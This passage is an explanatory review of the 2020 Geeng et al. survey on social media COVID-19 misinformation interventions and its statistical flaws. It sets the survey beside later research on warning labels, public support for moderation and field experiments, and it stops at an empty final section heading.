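# Social media interventions against COVID-19 misinformation: the 2020 study by Geeng, Francisco, West and Roesner

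## What did platforms show users in March 2020, and how did the study examine it?

Social media companies' interventions against false posts include attaching warnings, linking to official sources, moving posts down the feed and deleting them. In the first three months of 2020, as rumours about COVID-19 spread, Facebook, Twitter and Instagram introduced new interventions and repurposed older ones. Geeng, Francisco and colleagues (2020), in *Social Media COVID-19 Misinformation Interventions Viewed Positively, But Have Limited Impact*, surveyed 311 people about these interventions between 20 and 26 March. Most respondents approved of the ones they had seen, but only 4.2% of those who explained how they had found out that a claim was false credited a platform's label.

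### Three banners and two labels

The researchers showed respondents screenshots of five interventions. Three were generic banners, which are notices about COVID-19 in general that link to a health authority and don't assess individual posts. The other two were post-specific labels, which are warnings attached to one post.

A search triggered each of the banners. On Facebook, anyone who looked up COVID-19 or a related term saw a box pointing to official information. Facebook's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote in *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps* that the first of these notices appeared in January and that the company also placed them near the top of the News Feed in countries with person-to-person transmission. Twitter's banner started in January too, and extended an older prompt for people searching for vaccine information, according to Twitter's *Authoritative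 information about novel coronavirus*. By March it also responded to common misspellings. Twitter's *Stepping up our work to protect the public conversation around Covid-19* lists partnerships with national health agencies or the World Health Organization (WHO) in over 70 countries. Instagram's search banner was the newest, announced on 24 March, the fifth day of the survey (Instagram, 2020).

Searches about COVID-19 triggered the banner, so nobody had to decide whether any claim was true. Someone looking up case counts would get the same banner as someone looking up the theory that 5G masts cause the disease. Someone who came across the 5G theory while scrolling would not trigger the banner.

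Facebook's "False Information" label depended on ratings by human fact-checkers. It came out of the third-party fact-checking programme that Facebook began in December 2016, in which outside organisations rate posts and Facebook acts on the ratings. Lyons (2018), writing from inside the company, described the process in *Hard Questions*. Software picks out suspicious posts using signals such as user reports and disbelieving comments, and fact-checkers can also add posts themselves. An organisation certified by the International Fact-Checking Network then rates the post and writes an article explaining the facts. If the rating is "false", Facebook shows the post lower in the feed and alerts people who try to share it. The prominent label in the survey's screenshot dates from October 2019, when Rosen, Harbath and colleagues (2019), in *Helping to Protect the 2020 US Elections*, announced warnings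 placed over false photos and videos, with a link to the fact-checker's assessment.

The programme's weak point was a shortage of fact-checkers. Lyons conceded that there were too few to review all the potentially false claims online, and that a single claim could take hours or even days. According to Clegg, Facebook had over 55 partners covering 45 languages by March 2020. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says in *How fact-checking works* (2025) that software can copy a label to identical or nearly identical posts, but that a reworded version of the same claim generally gets no label. That account describes the programme as it runs outside the United States.

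Facebook also deleted false posts that could contribute to imminent physical harm. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2020), Clegg gave the example of the claim that drinking bleach protects against the virus. Facebook labeled other false posts, such as conspiracy theories about where the virus came from. So a respondent who remembered the label on a coronavirus post was probably remembering a claim that Facebook considered less dangerous.

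Twitter's "Manipulated media" label was not specific to health. Roth and Achuthan, who announced it for the company in February 2020, gave three tests: whether the media had been significantly altered or fabricated, whether it was shared deceptively, and whether it was likely to cause serious harm. Twitter's own teams applied the tests, and the company planned to draw on user reports and outside experts, according to Sophos' *Twitter bans deepfakes but only those likely to cause harm*. Labelling began on 5 March, and the first label went on an edited video of Joe Biden three days later, as The Spokesman-Review reported in *Twitter flags video retweeted by Trump as ‘manipulated media’*. The rule did not cover tweets that simply stated a falsehood about the virus. Twitter did not announce labels for disputed COVID-19 claims until 11 May (Seitz, 2020, *Twitter to label disputed COVID-19 tweets*,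 Associated Press), more than six weeks after the survey closed.

Of the five interventions, only Facebook's label marked false statements about COVID-19 as false. But the researchers didn't mention the virus when they asked people whether they had seen the label and then to think of a recent time they saw it. The label was months older than the pandemic measures, so some respondents may have been thinking of a political post instead.

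### Watching people scroll

Christine Geeng, the lead author, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington's school of computer science. Franziska Roesner, the senior author, co-directs the school's security and privacy laboratory. Tiona Francisco worked in the same school, and Jevin West worked in the university's Information School.

Before the survey, Geeng and Roesner had worked with the master's student Savanna Yee on a smaller study, *Fake News on Facebook and Twitter*, for CHI 2020, a conference on human-computer interaction. The university publicised it two days before the survey opened. The three researchers wanted to know what people do with a false post in their own feed when it seems to come from someone they follow. They built a browser extension that changed how randomly chosen posts looked on a participant's screen, so that a friend or a followed account appeared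 to have shared something the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked. They prepared nine such items for Facebook and seven for Twitter, including one claiming that New Zealand had pulled Fox News off the air and another showing a 450-pound dog.

The researchers did not tell the 25 participants about the fake posts at first. They said the study was about how people interact with different types of posts, interviewed the participants, and had them scroll while thinking aloud. At the end, they explained the deception and showed each person screenshots of all the fake posts. These posts appeared only on the screen the participant was using, so nobody could share them.

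Many participants scrolled past the fake posts because they were worn out by politics, took the post for an advertisement or did not want to spend the time. Some believed what they saw. One woman tried to retweet the New Zealand story because she wholeheartedly supported it, and a man "liked" a post that seemed to come from an LGBTQ group before reading it. Others were doubtful, and a few investigated by opening the article or hovering over the poster's icon. One participant clicked on a photograph that supposedly showed Bernie Sanders under arrest for throwing eggs at civil rights protesters, and found that the caption was false.

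None of the participants used Facebook's "i" button, which gave details about an article's source, and most had never noticed it. Roesner said in the Allen School's *Hey, check out this 450-pound dog!* that a lot of people are "trying to be good consumers of information and they're struggling". She was more hopeful in the university's press release, *How people investigate—or don't—fake news on Twitter and Facebook* (2020), where she said participants knew their feeds well enough to notice when something looked odd.

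A study of this kind can show the range of things people do but not how common each one is, especially when a third of the participants are students at one university and all of them lean left or call themselves independent. The survey included more people but involved no direct observation.

### The questionnaire and the coding

Geeng and colleagues wanted to know what people thought of the platforms' COVID-19 interventions, both the generic banners and the post-specific labels. Their second research question was how people had discovered that a piece of COVID-19 misinformation was false, and what part the interventions had played compared with other routes.

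The researchers recruited 202 people through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies, and 111 through their own contacts on Facebook and Twitter. They excluded two responses as disingenuous, leaving 311. Respondents had to be adults who had used at least one of the three platforms since 1 March.

For each screenshot, the researchers first asked whether the respondent had seen the intervention before. Only respondents who had seen it went on to describe in their own words what they had thought or felt, and to rate its helpfulness from 1 ("not at all helpful") to 5 ("extremely helpful"). The researchers also asked them whether they had clicked on the banner or, for labels, whether the label had changed their view of the post. This excluded opinions from people who had never seen an intervention, but it left fewer responses about each one. Of the respondents, 105 had seen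 Facebook's banner, 65 had seen its "False Information" label, and 30 had seen both.

In the second half of the survey, respondents recalled one time they had believed a false claim about COVID-19 and one time they had noticed someone else sharing one. For each, they ticked the ways they had learned the claim was false. They could tick several options, including a web search, a trusted health site, a comment from another user and a label from the platform.

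The team called the survey exploratory and tested no hypotheses, whereas researchers in a confirmatory study commit to a prediction before they see the data. The results are therefore better read as leads for later experiments, and the significance tests carry less weight than they normally would. When there is no real difference, about one test in twenty still passes the usual 5% threshold, and the team chose to report only significant comparisons (with one exception), so a reader cannot tell how many tests the team ran. The survey also could not measure a label's effect on belief, because the team did not assign some users to see a label and a control group to see the same post without one.

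Three of the researchers read a portion of the free-text answers and listed recurring themes, or codes, such as "annoying" or "it looked official". They reported 17 codes, though their tables list 16. Two coders then separately coded 46% of the answers, and one coder did the rest.

The double coding allows a check on whether two people reading the same answer would file it the same way. Raw agreement is a poor guide, because two coders who almost never use a code will agree almost all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

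κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the coders agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the code "I ignored it", the coders agreed on 98% of answers, but kappa was only 0.49 because they would have agreed on about 97% by chance.

Geeng and colleagues state that 87.5% of their categories reached a kappa of at least 0.61, the level conventionally called substantial agreement, but their appendix shows that at most 81% did. Three of the 16 codes fall short: "I ignored it", "cautious/suspicious of the banner" (0.42) and the catch-all "other" (0.09). A fourth, "positive", has no kappa. This missing score matters more than the overstated percentage because "positive" was the most frequent code in the final count. Kappa is undefined when both coders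 give every answer in the batch the same value, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides by zero. The check therefore never tested whether two readers could tell a positive answer from one that was not.

### Who answered, and what they could remember

The researchers used a convenience sample, meaning they recruited people who were easy to reach, and such people may differ from social media users in general. The sample skewed young. The largest age group, 18 to 24, had 130 people, or 42% of the sample, although the paper calls it a majority. Only 16 respondents were 55 or older. This is a gap because the CHI study had sought out older participants, on the grounds that older people shared fake news most often during the 2016 US election.

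Only 118 participants, or 38%, lived in the United States, so the statement in the paper's limitations section that most did is wrong. Portugal followed with 10% and the United Kingdom with just under 10%. Respondents outside the United States may have seen banners that differed from those in the screenshots. Among the Americans, 48 identified as Democrats, 34 as independents and 11 as Republicans. Eleven people are too few to support any conclusion about how Republicans felt, which matters because trust in the platforms was likely to divide along party lines.

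The team acknowledged that the 111 people recruited through the researchers' own networks probably leaned towards academics and people interested in computer security and privacy. Such people may well be quicker than average to spot a false claim unaided, and warier of Facebook. The team pooled them with the Prolific respondents and did not compare the two groups, so readers cannot tell how much they affected the results.

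The survey relies entirely on what people said they had thought or done, so its results are open to recall bias, which is error in how people remember past events. In the CHI sessions, one participant scrolled past a false anti-vaccination tweet and did not remember it when the researchers brought it up at the end of the same session. People asked about a banner they may have glimpsed weeks earlier will presumably do worse. Seven CHI participants also described checking suspicious stories against several sources or trusted outlets, yet nobody ran a web search while the researchers were watching. The sessions were short, so this does not prove that the seven were exaggerating, but it is a reason for caution about the survey's finding that web searches were one of the main ways people discovered a falsehood.

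The date of each response also matters, because the interventions were changing while people filled in the questionnaire. Anyone who answered about Instagram's search banner before it was announced on 24 March may have been thinking of an older notice, which BuzzFeed News described in *Instagram Has Implemented A Disclaimer For People Searching The #Coronavirus Hashtag*. On 25 March Facebook reported that it had opened a COVID-19 information centre the week before and had recently started deleting claims that physical distancing does not work. People who took the survey on its first day may therefore have used a different version of Facebook from those who took it on the last day.

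## What did users think of the banners and labels?

Geeng and colleagues report that the 30 respondents who had seen both of Facebook's interventions found the label much more helpful than the banner. The median rating on the five-point scale was 4 ("very helpful") for the "False Information" label and 2 ("slightly helpful") for the COVID-19 banner.

### The label against the banner

The researchers tested the difference with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two ratings given by the same person. The test involves finding the gap between each person's two ratings, leaving out anyone who rated both the same, and ranking the remaining gaps from smallest to largest. The ranks are then added up separately for people who preferred the label and people who preferred the banner. If people had no overall preference, the two totals would be about equal. The smaller total, for the banner,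 was only 4, so at most two people preferred the banner.

The other printed figures for the test are inconsistent. Geeng and colleagues give Z = -4.13, p = 0.018 and r = 0.75. Z measures how far the rank totals are from an even split, and p is the chance of a split at least that uneven if people had no preference. The effect size, r, is Z without its minus sign, divided by the square root of the number of people. With 30 people, that does give 0.75, which is large. But under the usual normal approximation, a Z of -4.13 gives a p of about 0.00004, not 0.018, and Geeng and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. A rank total of 4 would fit the printed p if about 10 of the 30 people had rated the two interventions differently, and it would fit the printed Z if about 24 had. Both p-values are below the usual 5% threshold, so the preference for the label is statistically significant whichever figure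 is wrong.

The same problem matters more for the comparison between Facebook's banner and Twitter's. Among the 26 people who had seen both, the medians were 2 and 3, and the researchers reported no statistically significant difference (Z = -2.11, p = 0.06, r = 0.41). But a Z of -2.11 normally corresponds to a p of about 0.035, which would count as significant, so Twitter's banner may well have been more popular.

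Geeng and colleagues conclude that people find post-specific interventions more helpful than generic ones. That is a broad claim to base on one label and one banner from the same company. They also collected ratings for Twitter's "Manipulated media" label and Instagram's search banner, but they report no separate figures for either. Users may have found Twitter's label no more helpful than its banner, or too few may have seen the label for a comparison.

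"Helpful" could also mean different things for the two formats. A label helps if it tells someone that a post is false, while a banner helps if it leads them to new information. Many respondents felt they already had plenty of information.

### Clicks and comments

Few people said they had followed the banners' links. Of the 105 who had seen Facebook's banner, 14 (13.3%) remembered clicking on it, compared with 19 of the 58 (32.8%) who had seen Twitter's. The researchers did not test this difference, and some people were in both groups. The rate may have been lower for Facebook because some respondents were thinking of its News Feed notices, which also reached people who weren't looking for information about the virus.

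People who didn't click on an intervention may still have approved of it. When respondents described in their own words what an intervention had made them think or feel, the coders marked 150 of the 246 answers (61%) as positive and 39 as neutral. In another 27, people called the intervention unnecessary because they were already informed. The researchers found this view both among people who liked the interventions and among people who didn't. In six answers, people mentioned that the notice looked official.

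Outright complaints were much rarer. Twelve answers called an intervention annoying, eight were cautious or suspicious about it, seven expressed distrust of the company behind it, and six said it had come too late. Four people mistook a banner for an advertisement, three were angry, and two worried that platforms could abuse the interventions to censor people. One respondent objected that the label "assumes people are morons". The coders could count an answer in more than one category, so these complaints came from at most 42 answers, or 17%.

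The totals combine all five interventions, so they can't show whether people wrote more warmly about labels than about banners, or whether the seven who distrusted the company meant Facebook or Twitter. The 246 answers may also have come from fewer than 246 people, since the questionnaire had a separate comment box for each intervention a respondent had seen.

Geeng and colleagues raised the possibility of warning fatigue, an idea from computer security research on pop-up warnings, in which people stop noticing warnings that appear too often. They cited 27 responses from people who, they wrote, had ignored the banner because they had already seen so much about COVID-19. But 27 is the count for the code "unnecessary because I'm already informed". Nineteen responses were coded as ignoring an intervention, and another 10 remarked that such banners had become common.

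None of these counts measures fatigue directly. A well-informed person can find a banner redundant the first time they see it, but fatigue builds up with repetition, and the researchers did not ask how often people had seen each notice. The study would also have missed the most fatigued people, because someone who had stopped noticing the banners would probably have said they had never seen one and then skipped the questions about it.

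### Approval among the wider public

Geeng and colleagues had too few Republicans in their sample to compare the parties. Saltz, Barari and colleagues surveyed 1,207 Americans for *Misinformation interventions are common, divisive, and poorly understood* (2021) and found much less agreement than Geeng and colleagues had. Their respondents came from a commercial online panel, with quotas to match the population on age, gender and income.

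Almost half of their respondents (49%) had seen a platform's credibility label since the November 2020 election. Many (40%) overestimated how much platforms checked, believing that they checked most or all content for accuracy, and another 17.5% weren't sure.

Saltz and colleagues measured support by combining answers to several questions about labels, removals and reductions in reach into a single score. Strong Democrats scored close to the maximum. Republicans scored about one standard deviation lower, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average strong Democrat was more supportive than roughly five in six Republicans. Independents scored closer to Republicans than to strong Democrats. A sample with more Democrats than Republicans, like the American part of Geeng and colleagues' survey, will therefore make approval look more widespread than it is.

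Republicans opposed labels about as much as they opposed deletion, even though a label leaves the post in place. Saltz and colleagues concluded that people were divided over whether platforms should intervene at all. This is consistent with the finding that Facebook's label seemed more helpful than its banner, because a person can find one notice more useful than another and still object to both. The division suggests that a better-designed notice would win over few of the people who object on principle.

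Trust in institutions also predicted support, and the link was strongest among Republicans. The trust measure covered confidence in elected officials, fact-checkers, news outlets, universities and social media companies. Its correlation with being a Democrat was only 0.14, so trust was not simply a stand-in for party. The seven answers that mentioned distrust of the company may therefore reflect a wider distrust that is more common outside the sample. About seven in ten Americans say social media companies have too much political power, according to St. Aubin (2026), in *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power in Politics*.

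Geeng and colleagues suggested that people might accept more intervention from platforms about a pandemic than about other subjects, and later polls fit that idea. In Boston University's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info* (2025), 72% of 1,003 adults agreed that platforms may remove inaccurate posts about public health, as did 61% of Republicans. A few weeks later, in Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online content*, 60% of 5,123 adults wanted technology companies to restrict false information in general, as did 47% of Republicans.

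Differences in wording probably explain part of the gap. Pew's respondents had to favour restrictions "even if it limits freedom of information", while the Boston question included no such trade-off and described the posts as inaccurate. Someone who doubts that platforms can identify false posts could still agree that they should be allowed to remove them.

### Fairness and support

Many Republicans accept that platforms have a right to moderate. A data brief from Florida State University's IGC (2026) found that solid majorities of Americans, across party lines, agree that free speech does not oblige a private platform to host everyone's views. The stronger objection seems to be that platforms moderate unfairly. When Saltz and colleagues asked about labels that people considered inappropriate, 59% of strong Republicans and 43% of strong Democrats blamed biased judgement.

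In *Public Support for Misinformation Interventions Depends On Perceived Fairness, Effectiveness, and Intrusiveness*, King, Phillips and Carley (2026) compared fairness with other possible reasons for supporting an intervention. They recruited 1,010 American social media users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and told half of them that platforms would carry out the interventions and the other half that the government would. Each person rated eight of ten interventions, chosen at random, on five-point scales for support, fairness, effectiveness and intrusiveness.

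Fairness had the strongest link with support. With the other ratings held constant, an intervention that scored one point higher on fairness scored 0.584 points higher on support. The corresponding figures were 0.341 for effectiveness and -0.083 for intrusiveness. All three are averages over the two versions of the survey. For interventions run by platforms, the coefficients in King and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title were slightly higher for fairness (0.624) and slightly lower for effectiveness (0.302).

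The most popular intervention in this study was notifying users who had posted misinformation, followed by publicly labelling the posts. Permanent bans for repeat offenders got little support, even though many respondents expected them to work. The 2020 questionnaire had a scale for helpfulness, which is close to effectiveness, but none for fairness. Its ratings may therefore be a poor guide to whether people wanted the interventions, and the comments about censorship and distrust may deserve more attention even though there were few of them.

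King and colleagues did not vary how fair an intervention was, so people may have called an intervention fair because they already liked it, rather than liked it because it was fair. Their convenience sample had twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Republicans supported interventions less than Democrats did, by about 0.28 points on the five-point scale, and put slightly more weight on fairness.

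King and colleagues and Saltz and colleagues both found that people who use more platforms are also more supportive. Emerson College Polling's *Trust Lags Behind Use* found a similar pattern for labels on AI-generated content. In that April 2025 poll, 55% of people who used social media at least a few times a day wanted platforms to label such content, compared with 38% of people who never used social media. Geeng and colleagues heard only from social media users who had noticed an intervention, so the reactions were probably more favourable than they would have been among adults in general.

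### Who should do the judging

A label also depends on trust in whoever decides that a post is false. In the Boston University poll, 63% accepted independent fact-checkers as judges of unverified health posts. Only 48% accepted Community Notes, a system in which users write notes that appear on a post once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. Few people objected to either (16% for fact-checkers and 19% for Community Notes). The main difference was that a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed about Community Notes, perhaps because they were less familiar with them.

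Research on people who see the notes is more favourable. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of four years of studies, found that users generally prefer the notes to plain misinformation flags. This is compatible with the poll result, because the poll was about who should check posts. Unlike a plain flag, a note includes an explanation, which people may like without having much faith in the crowd that wrote it.

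Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026), in *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, reviewed 21 studies and judged that people tend to trust professional fact-checkers more than community ones, but that trust in both is fragile. People distrust professionals whom they see as partisan or part of an elite, and they distrust community notes when they suspect that one side is writing most of them. More than half of the studies were American. Thirteen of the 21 dealt with Community Notes (formerly Birdwatch), so the review has less evidence on labels like Facebook's.

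The generic banners did not require anyone to judge individual posts, but they depended on the reputation of the health authorities they linked to. In the United States, trust in federal agencies has since shifted by party. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults, found that 49% of Republicans had at least moderate trust in what federal agencies say about the government, up from 26% in 2024, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. On vaccine safety and recommendations, 17% of all adults highly trusted federal information and 62% had little or no trust in it. Democrats would probably be less receptive to a banner linking to a federal health agency today than in March 2020.

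## Did the labels change what people believed?

Most survey respondents who had believed a post before seeing Facebook's label on it said the label changed their minds, but very few respondents had learned from a label that something was false. Later experiments confirm that labels reduce belief in the posts that carry them, though probably by much less than respondents' accounts suggest.

### How people discovered that a claim was false

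Of the 240 people who told Geeng and colleagues how they had learned that a claim was false, only 4.2%, about 10 people, said the platform had labelled it. The most common answer, at 71.7%, was "I knew it wasn't true". Searching the web was cited by 39.6%, and 37.1% had gone to a trusted source such as a health agency's site. A further source was other people, with 19.2% citing a correcting comment on social media and 12.1% saying someone had corrected the claim to them directly.

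These percentages add up to far more than 100 because respondents could tick several answers. Geeng and colleagues overlooked this when they wrote that 76.7% of participants discovered falsehoods through web searches or trusted health sites. That figure is the sum of 39.6 and 37.1, so it counts twice anyone who did both. The true share is between 39.6%, if everyone who visited a health site also searched the web, and 76.7%, if nobody did both. A web search is an obvious way to reach a health agency's site, so the overlap was probably large.

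Many of the 240 people may never have believed the false claim, so a label would have had no belief to correct. About 247 respondents had noticed someone else sharing a false claim about COVID-19, while only about 105 said they had believed one. Geeng and colleagues describe the percentages as covering both situations, but 240 is very close to 238, the number of people who said what they did after noticing someone else's false claim. The percentages may therefore come mostly from people describing false claims that others shared.

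The 4.2% also covers claims that no label could have reached. The questionnaire let people say they had encountered the claim by word of mouth, on a news site or in a messaging app, but the researchers did not publish a breakdown of these sources. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee, Facebook (2020) explained that its messaging service WhatsApp marked forwarded messages with arrows, but the arrows did not indicate whether a message was true. Labels may have accounted for more than 4.2% of discoveries among claims that people encountered on Facebook.

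People who still believe a false claim can't report having discovered that it is false. The survey left out all such cases, so the share of false beliefs that labels corrected is probably even smaller than the share of remembered discoveries that came from labels.

### What people said about the label

Of the 65 people who had seen Facebook's "False Information" label, 21 said they no longer believed the labeled post, and about 33 said they had already disbelieved it. Two still believed it and two believed it more. The paper doesn't account for the other seven, who may have ticked "other" or skipped the question.

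Excluding the seven people and those who already disbelieved the post leaves 25 whom the label could have persuaded. Of these, 21 (84%) said it had. If all seven had believed the post and continued to believe it, the share would be 66%. Even if these 25 people were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 84% figure would run from about 65% to 94%.

A label can persuade most of the believers who see it and still correct few false beliefs overall, if most false posts have no label. In an invented example, 1,000 people each believe a different false post, and the platform labels 5% of the posts, so 50 people see a label. If 84% of them change their minds, the labels correct 42 people, or 4.2% of the original 1,000. Persuading all 50 would correct only eight more people, while labelling twice as many posts would correct another 42 at the same success rate.

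Geeng and colleagues drew the same lesson and urged platforms to label far more posts. But their advice depends on the label having been as persuasive as people said, and recall can't establish that. Someone who stopped believing a post may have heard the truth on the news that evening and credited the label. Others may have been fooled but preferred to say that they never believed the post. Asking people whether the label changed their view also encouraged them to think of it as the cause.

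A control group helps with the first of these problems because it shows how beliefs change without a correction. In *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers’ false beliefs?*, a study of young people in China, the researchers asked two groups about a fake story twice and showed only one group a fact-check in between. Disbelief in the story rose from 43.1% to 65.4% in that group and fell from 18.7% to 17.4% in the other. This suggests that the fact-check worked, but disbelief was already much higher in the first group, so the groups may also have differed in how readily they changed their minds. Random assignment in a large enough sample usually prevents such a gap.

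### Experiments with random assignment

Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. In each experiment, a randomly chosen control group saw no labels. The experiments ran on American online survey panels in 2021 and 2022, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). Participants saw 12 to 36 headlines, some true and some false. In 10 experiments they judged whether the headlines were accurate, and in the other 11 they said how likely they were to share them.

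Labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%, both in relative terms. If 40 of 100 people believed a headline without a label, about 29 would believe it with one.

The 27.6% figure is far below 84%. The two aren't exactly comparable, because Facebook's label in 2020 could cover the whole post, while participants in an experiment could still read the headline. But the gap is large enough to suggest that people in the survey overestimated the label's effect. If the invented example used 27.6% instead of 84%, labels would correct about 14 people in 1,000 rather than 42. To correct 42, the platform would have to label about 15% of false posts, three times as many.

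Martel and Rand focused mainly on people who distrust fact-checkers. They measured trust with eight questions, such as how often people can rely on professional fact-checkers to check the news fairly, and found that people further to the political right trusted them less. Among the most distrustful participants, labels still reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. So the Republicans who opposed labels in Saltz and colleagues' survey might still have been influenced by them.

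Several explanations are possible. People may think that fact-checkers choose their targets unfairly and still accept that a particular headline is false. A warning may prompt them to read the headline more closely and notice for themselves that something is wrong. They may also worry that sharing a post visibly marked as disputed will hurt their reputation, which would help explain why the most distrustful participants reduced their sharing more than their belief.

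### Could labels make things worse?

One fear about labels is the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief it targets. The idea comes largely from a 2010 experiment by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) recounts that strong conservatives in the experiment became more likely to believe George W. Bush's false statements about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq after reading a correction. Later studies, including one that Nyhan worked on, did not find similar effects.

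Geeng and colleagues took their results as further evidence against backfire, since only two of the 65 people said they had believed the post more. Two people are too few to show much in either direction. Martel and Rand's experiments are better evidence, because they found no backfire on average even among people who distrust fact-checkers, who are the most likely to react against a label.

The implied truth effect is harder to dismiss. It concerns the posts without labels: if people know that a platform labels false posts, they may assume that a post with no label has passed a check. Pennycook and colleagues showed that this can be a reasonable inference. Suppose a reader thinks a headline has a probability p of being true, and that fact-checkers catch and label a proportion q of false headlines. If fact-checkers never label a true headline by mistake, Bayes' rule gives the probability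 that an unlabelled headline is true:

P(true | no label) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q))

If a headline seems as likely to be true as false, a reader who thinks fact-checkers catch 5% of falsehoods should raise the probability that it is true from 0.5 to only about 0.51 on seeing no label. A reader who thinks they catch 80% should raise it to about 0.83. People who overestimate how much platforms check, as many did in Saltz and colleagues' survey, therefore risk trusting unlabeled headlines too much.

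Pennycook and colleagues first tested the idea on 5,271 Americans in 2017. Everyone saw 12 true and 12 false headlines laid out like Facebook posts. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Compared with the control group, these participants rated those six headlines as somewhat less accurate and the headlines without warnings as somewhat more accurate.

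The second experiment, with 1,568 people, used a blunter "FALSE" label and asked about sharing. People who saw no labels were willing to share 29.8% of the false stories. People who saw labels on some stories were willing to share 36.2% of the unlabelled false ones, MIT News reported. They were willing to share 16.1% of the labelled ones, according to Engineers Ireland's *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*.

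On these numbers, labels reduce the overall sharing of false stories only if they cover at least 32% of them. Below that, the extra sharing of unlabelled stories outweighs the reduction for labelled ones. The real threshold may be lower, because people who rarely see a label have less reason to draw conclusions from its absence. Also, participants judged headlines in a survey, where the contrast between labelled and unlabelled items is more noticeable than in a busy feed. Martel and Rand's main results don't settle whether labels reduce sharing overall, because they cover only labelled false posts.

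Pennycook and colleagues also tried marking some true stories as "TRUE", so a story with neither mark was clearly one that nobody had checked. Participants were then willing to share only 26.9% of the unmarked false stories, slightly fewer than in the control group. Marking true stories removes the problem but gives fact-checkers more work.

Labels can also make people doubt accurate information. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels for AI-generated images, cites an experiment in which three kinds of intervention had this effect, though they also reduced belief in misinformation. This is the opposite of the implied truth effect. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether people take a label as a sign that the platform has checked everything else or as a reminder that posts are often false.

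### Facebook's 40 million labels

Facebook published its own evidence that labels worked. In April 2020, Guy Rosen, its vice-president for integrity, wrote in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* that the company had displayed warnings on about 40 million COVID-19 posts in March, based on around 4,000 fact-checking articles. He said that when people saw the warnings, 95% of the time they did not go on to view the original content. In April, the company labelled about 50 million pieces of content, based on around 7,500 articles.

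Forty million labels from 4,000 articles is an average of 10,000 labelled posts per article, so the software that finds copies clearly applied most of the labels. The total does not show what proportion of false posts had labels, because Facebook did not say how many false posts there were. When the British committee asked what proportion of people who saw flagged misinformation received an alert, Facebook answered that 100% of those who saw content "already flagged as false" by its fact-checkers would get the extra context. This leaves out everyone who saw a false post that the fact-checkers had not yet checked or never checked.

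UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) cites an estimate that, among COVID-19 vaccine posts on Facebook, misleading material that fact-checkers never flagged had about 46 times the total impact of everything they flagged. Much of the unflagged material may have been misleading without being strictly false, in which case hiring more fact-checkers would not have been enough to get it labelled.

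The 95% figure is also hard to interpret because Facebook gave no figure for similar posts without warnings. David Rand, who worked on both the implied truth experiments and the 21 pooled ones, told Quartz that people click on very little in their Facebook feeds anyway. If only 5% of people would have opened a post without a warning, a 5% click rate with one is no improvement.

The objection applies best to links, because people can read a false headline without clicking. When the warning completely covered a photo or video, people who didn't click didn't see it. For those posts the figure probably does reflect a real drop in exposure, but it doesn't measure belief. *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions* (Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy, 2025) makes the similar point that measures such as clicks and shares can change without any change in what people think.

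Meta has since published a figure on sharing that is open to the same objection. According to Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024), at least 53% of European users who are about to share a post decide not to when warned that a fact-checker has rated it false. Maldita.es is a fact-checking organisation, so it has an interest in the result. Some of those users might have changed their minds without a warning, or because of the extra step it adds. Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev found in an experiment with French Facebook users (*Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, 2022) that each additional click needed to share a false statement substantially reduced sharing.

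### Evidence from live platforms

Researchers outside the companies can rarely run experiments on Facebook itself. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that outside researchers can't change what users see or find out exactly what each person saw. Companies also collaborate with only a few selected academics. One way round this is to compare fact-checked posts with posts that happened not to get a fact-check.

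Cagé, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, studied fact-checking at Agence France-Presse (AFP), a news agency that rates posts for Facebook. One of the researchers worked as a fact-checker at AFP for 18 months from December 2021 and collected data on 944 false narratives, according to Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement*. The AFP team checked some and passed over others, for instance because it ran out of time. The researchers compared how the circulation of each group changed.

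Fact-checking reduced circulation by about 8%, and the drop came entirely from stories rated "false". It also more than doubled the rate at which people deleted their posts, and people whose posts appeared in fact-checked stories became less likely to share misinformation later. The deletions suggest the programme affected people's decisions as well as Facebook's ranking of posts. But Facebook both labelled false posts and showed them to fewer people, so the 8% can't be attributed to labels alone. AFP also skipped some stories because it couldn't find definitive evidence, and those may have spread differently from the ones it could disprove.

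The effect is much smaller than in Henry and colleagues' experiment, where fact-checking reduced the sharing of false statements by about 45%. People in that experiment saw the fact-check before they decided whether to share, whereas on Facebook a fact-check could take days, and by then many people had already shared the post. Results from Twitter are even weaker. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* describes a study in which labels had no overall effect on how much people interacted with tweets, although warnings with a good explanation could reduce interaction.

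All these field results concern circulation or behaviour. None of the studies included survey data on whether the people who saw a label on the live platform believed the post.

### How much could labels change across a population?

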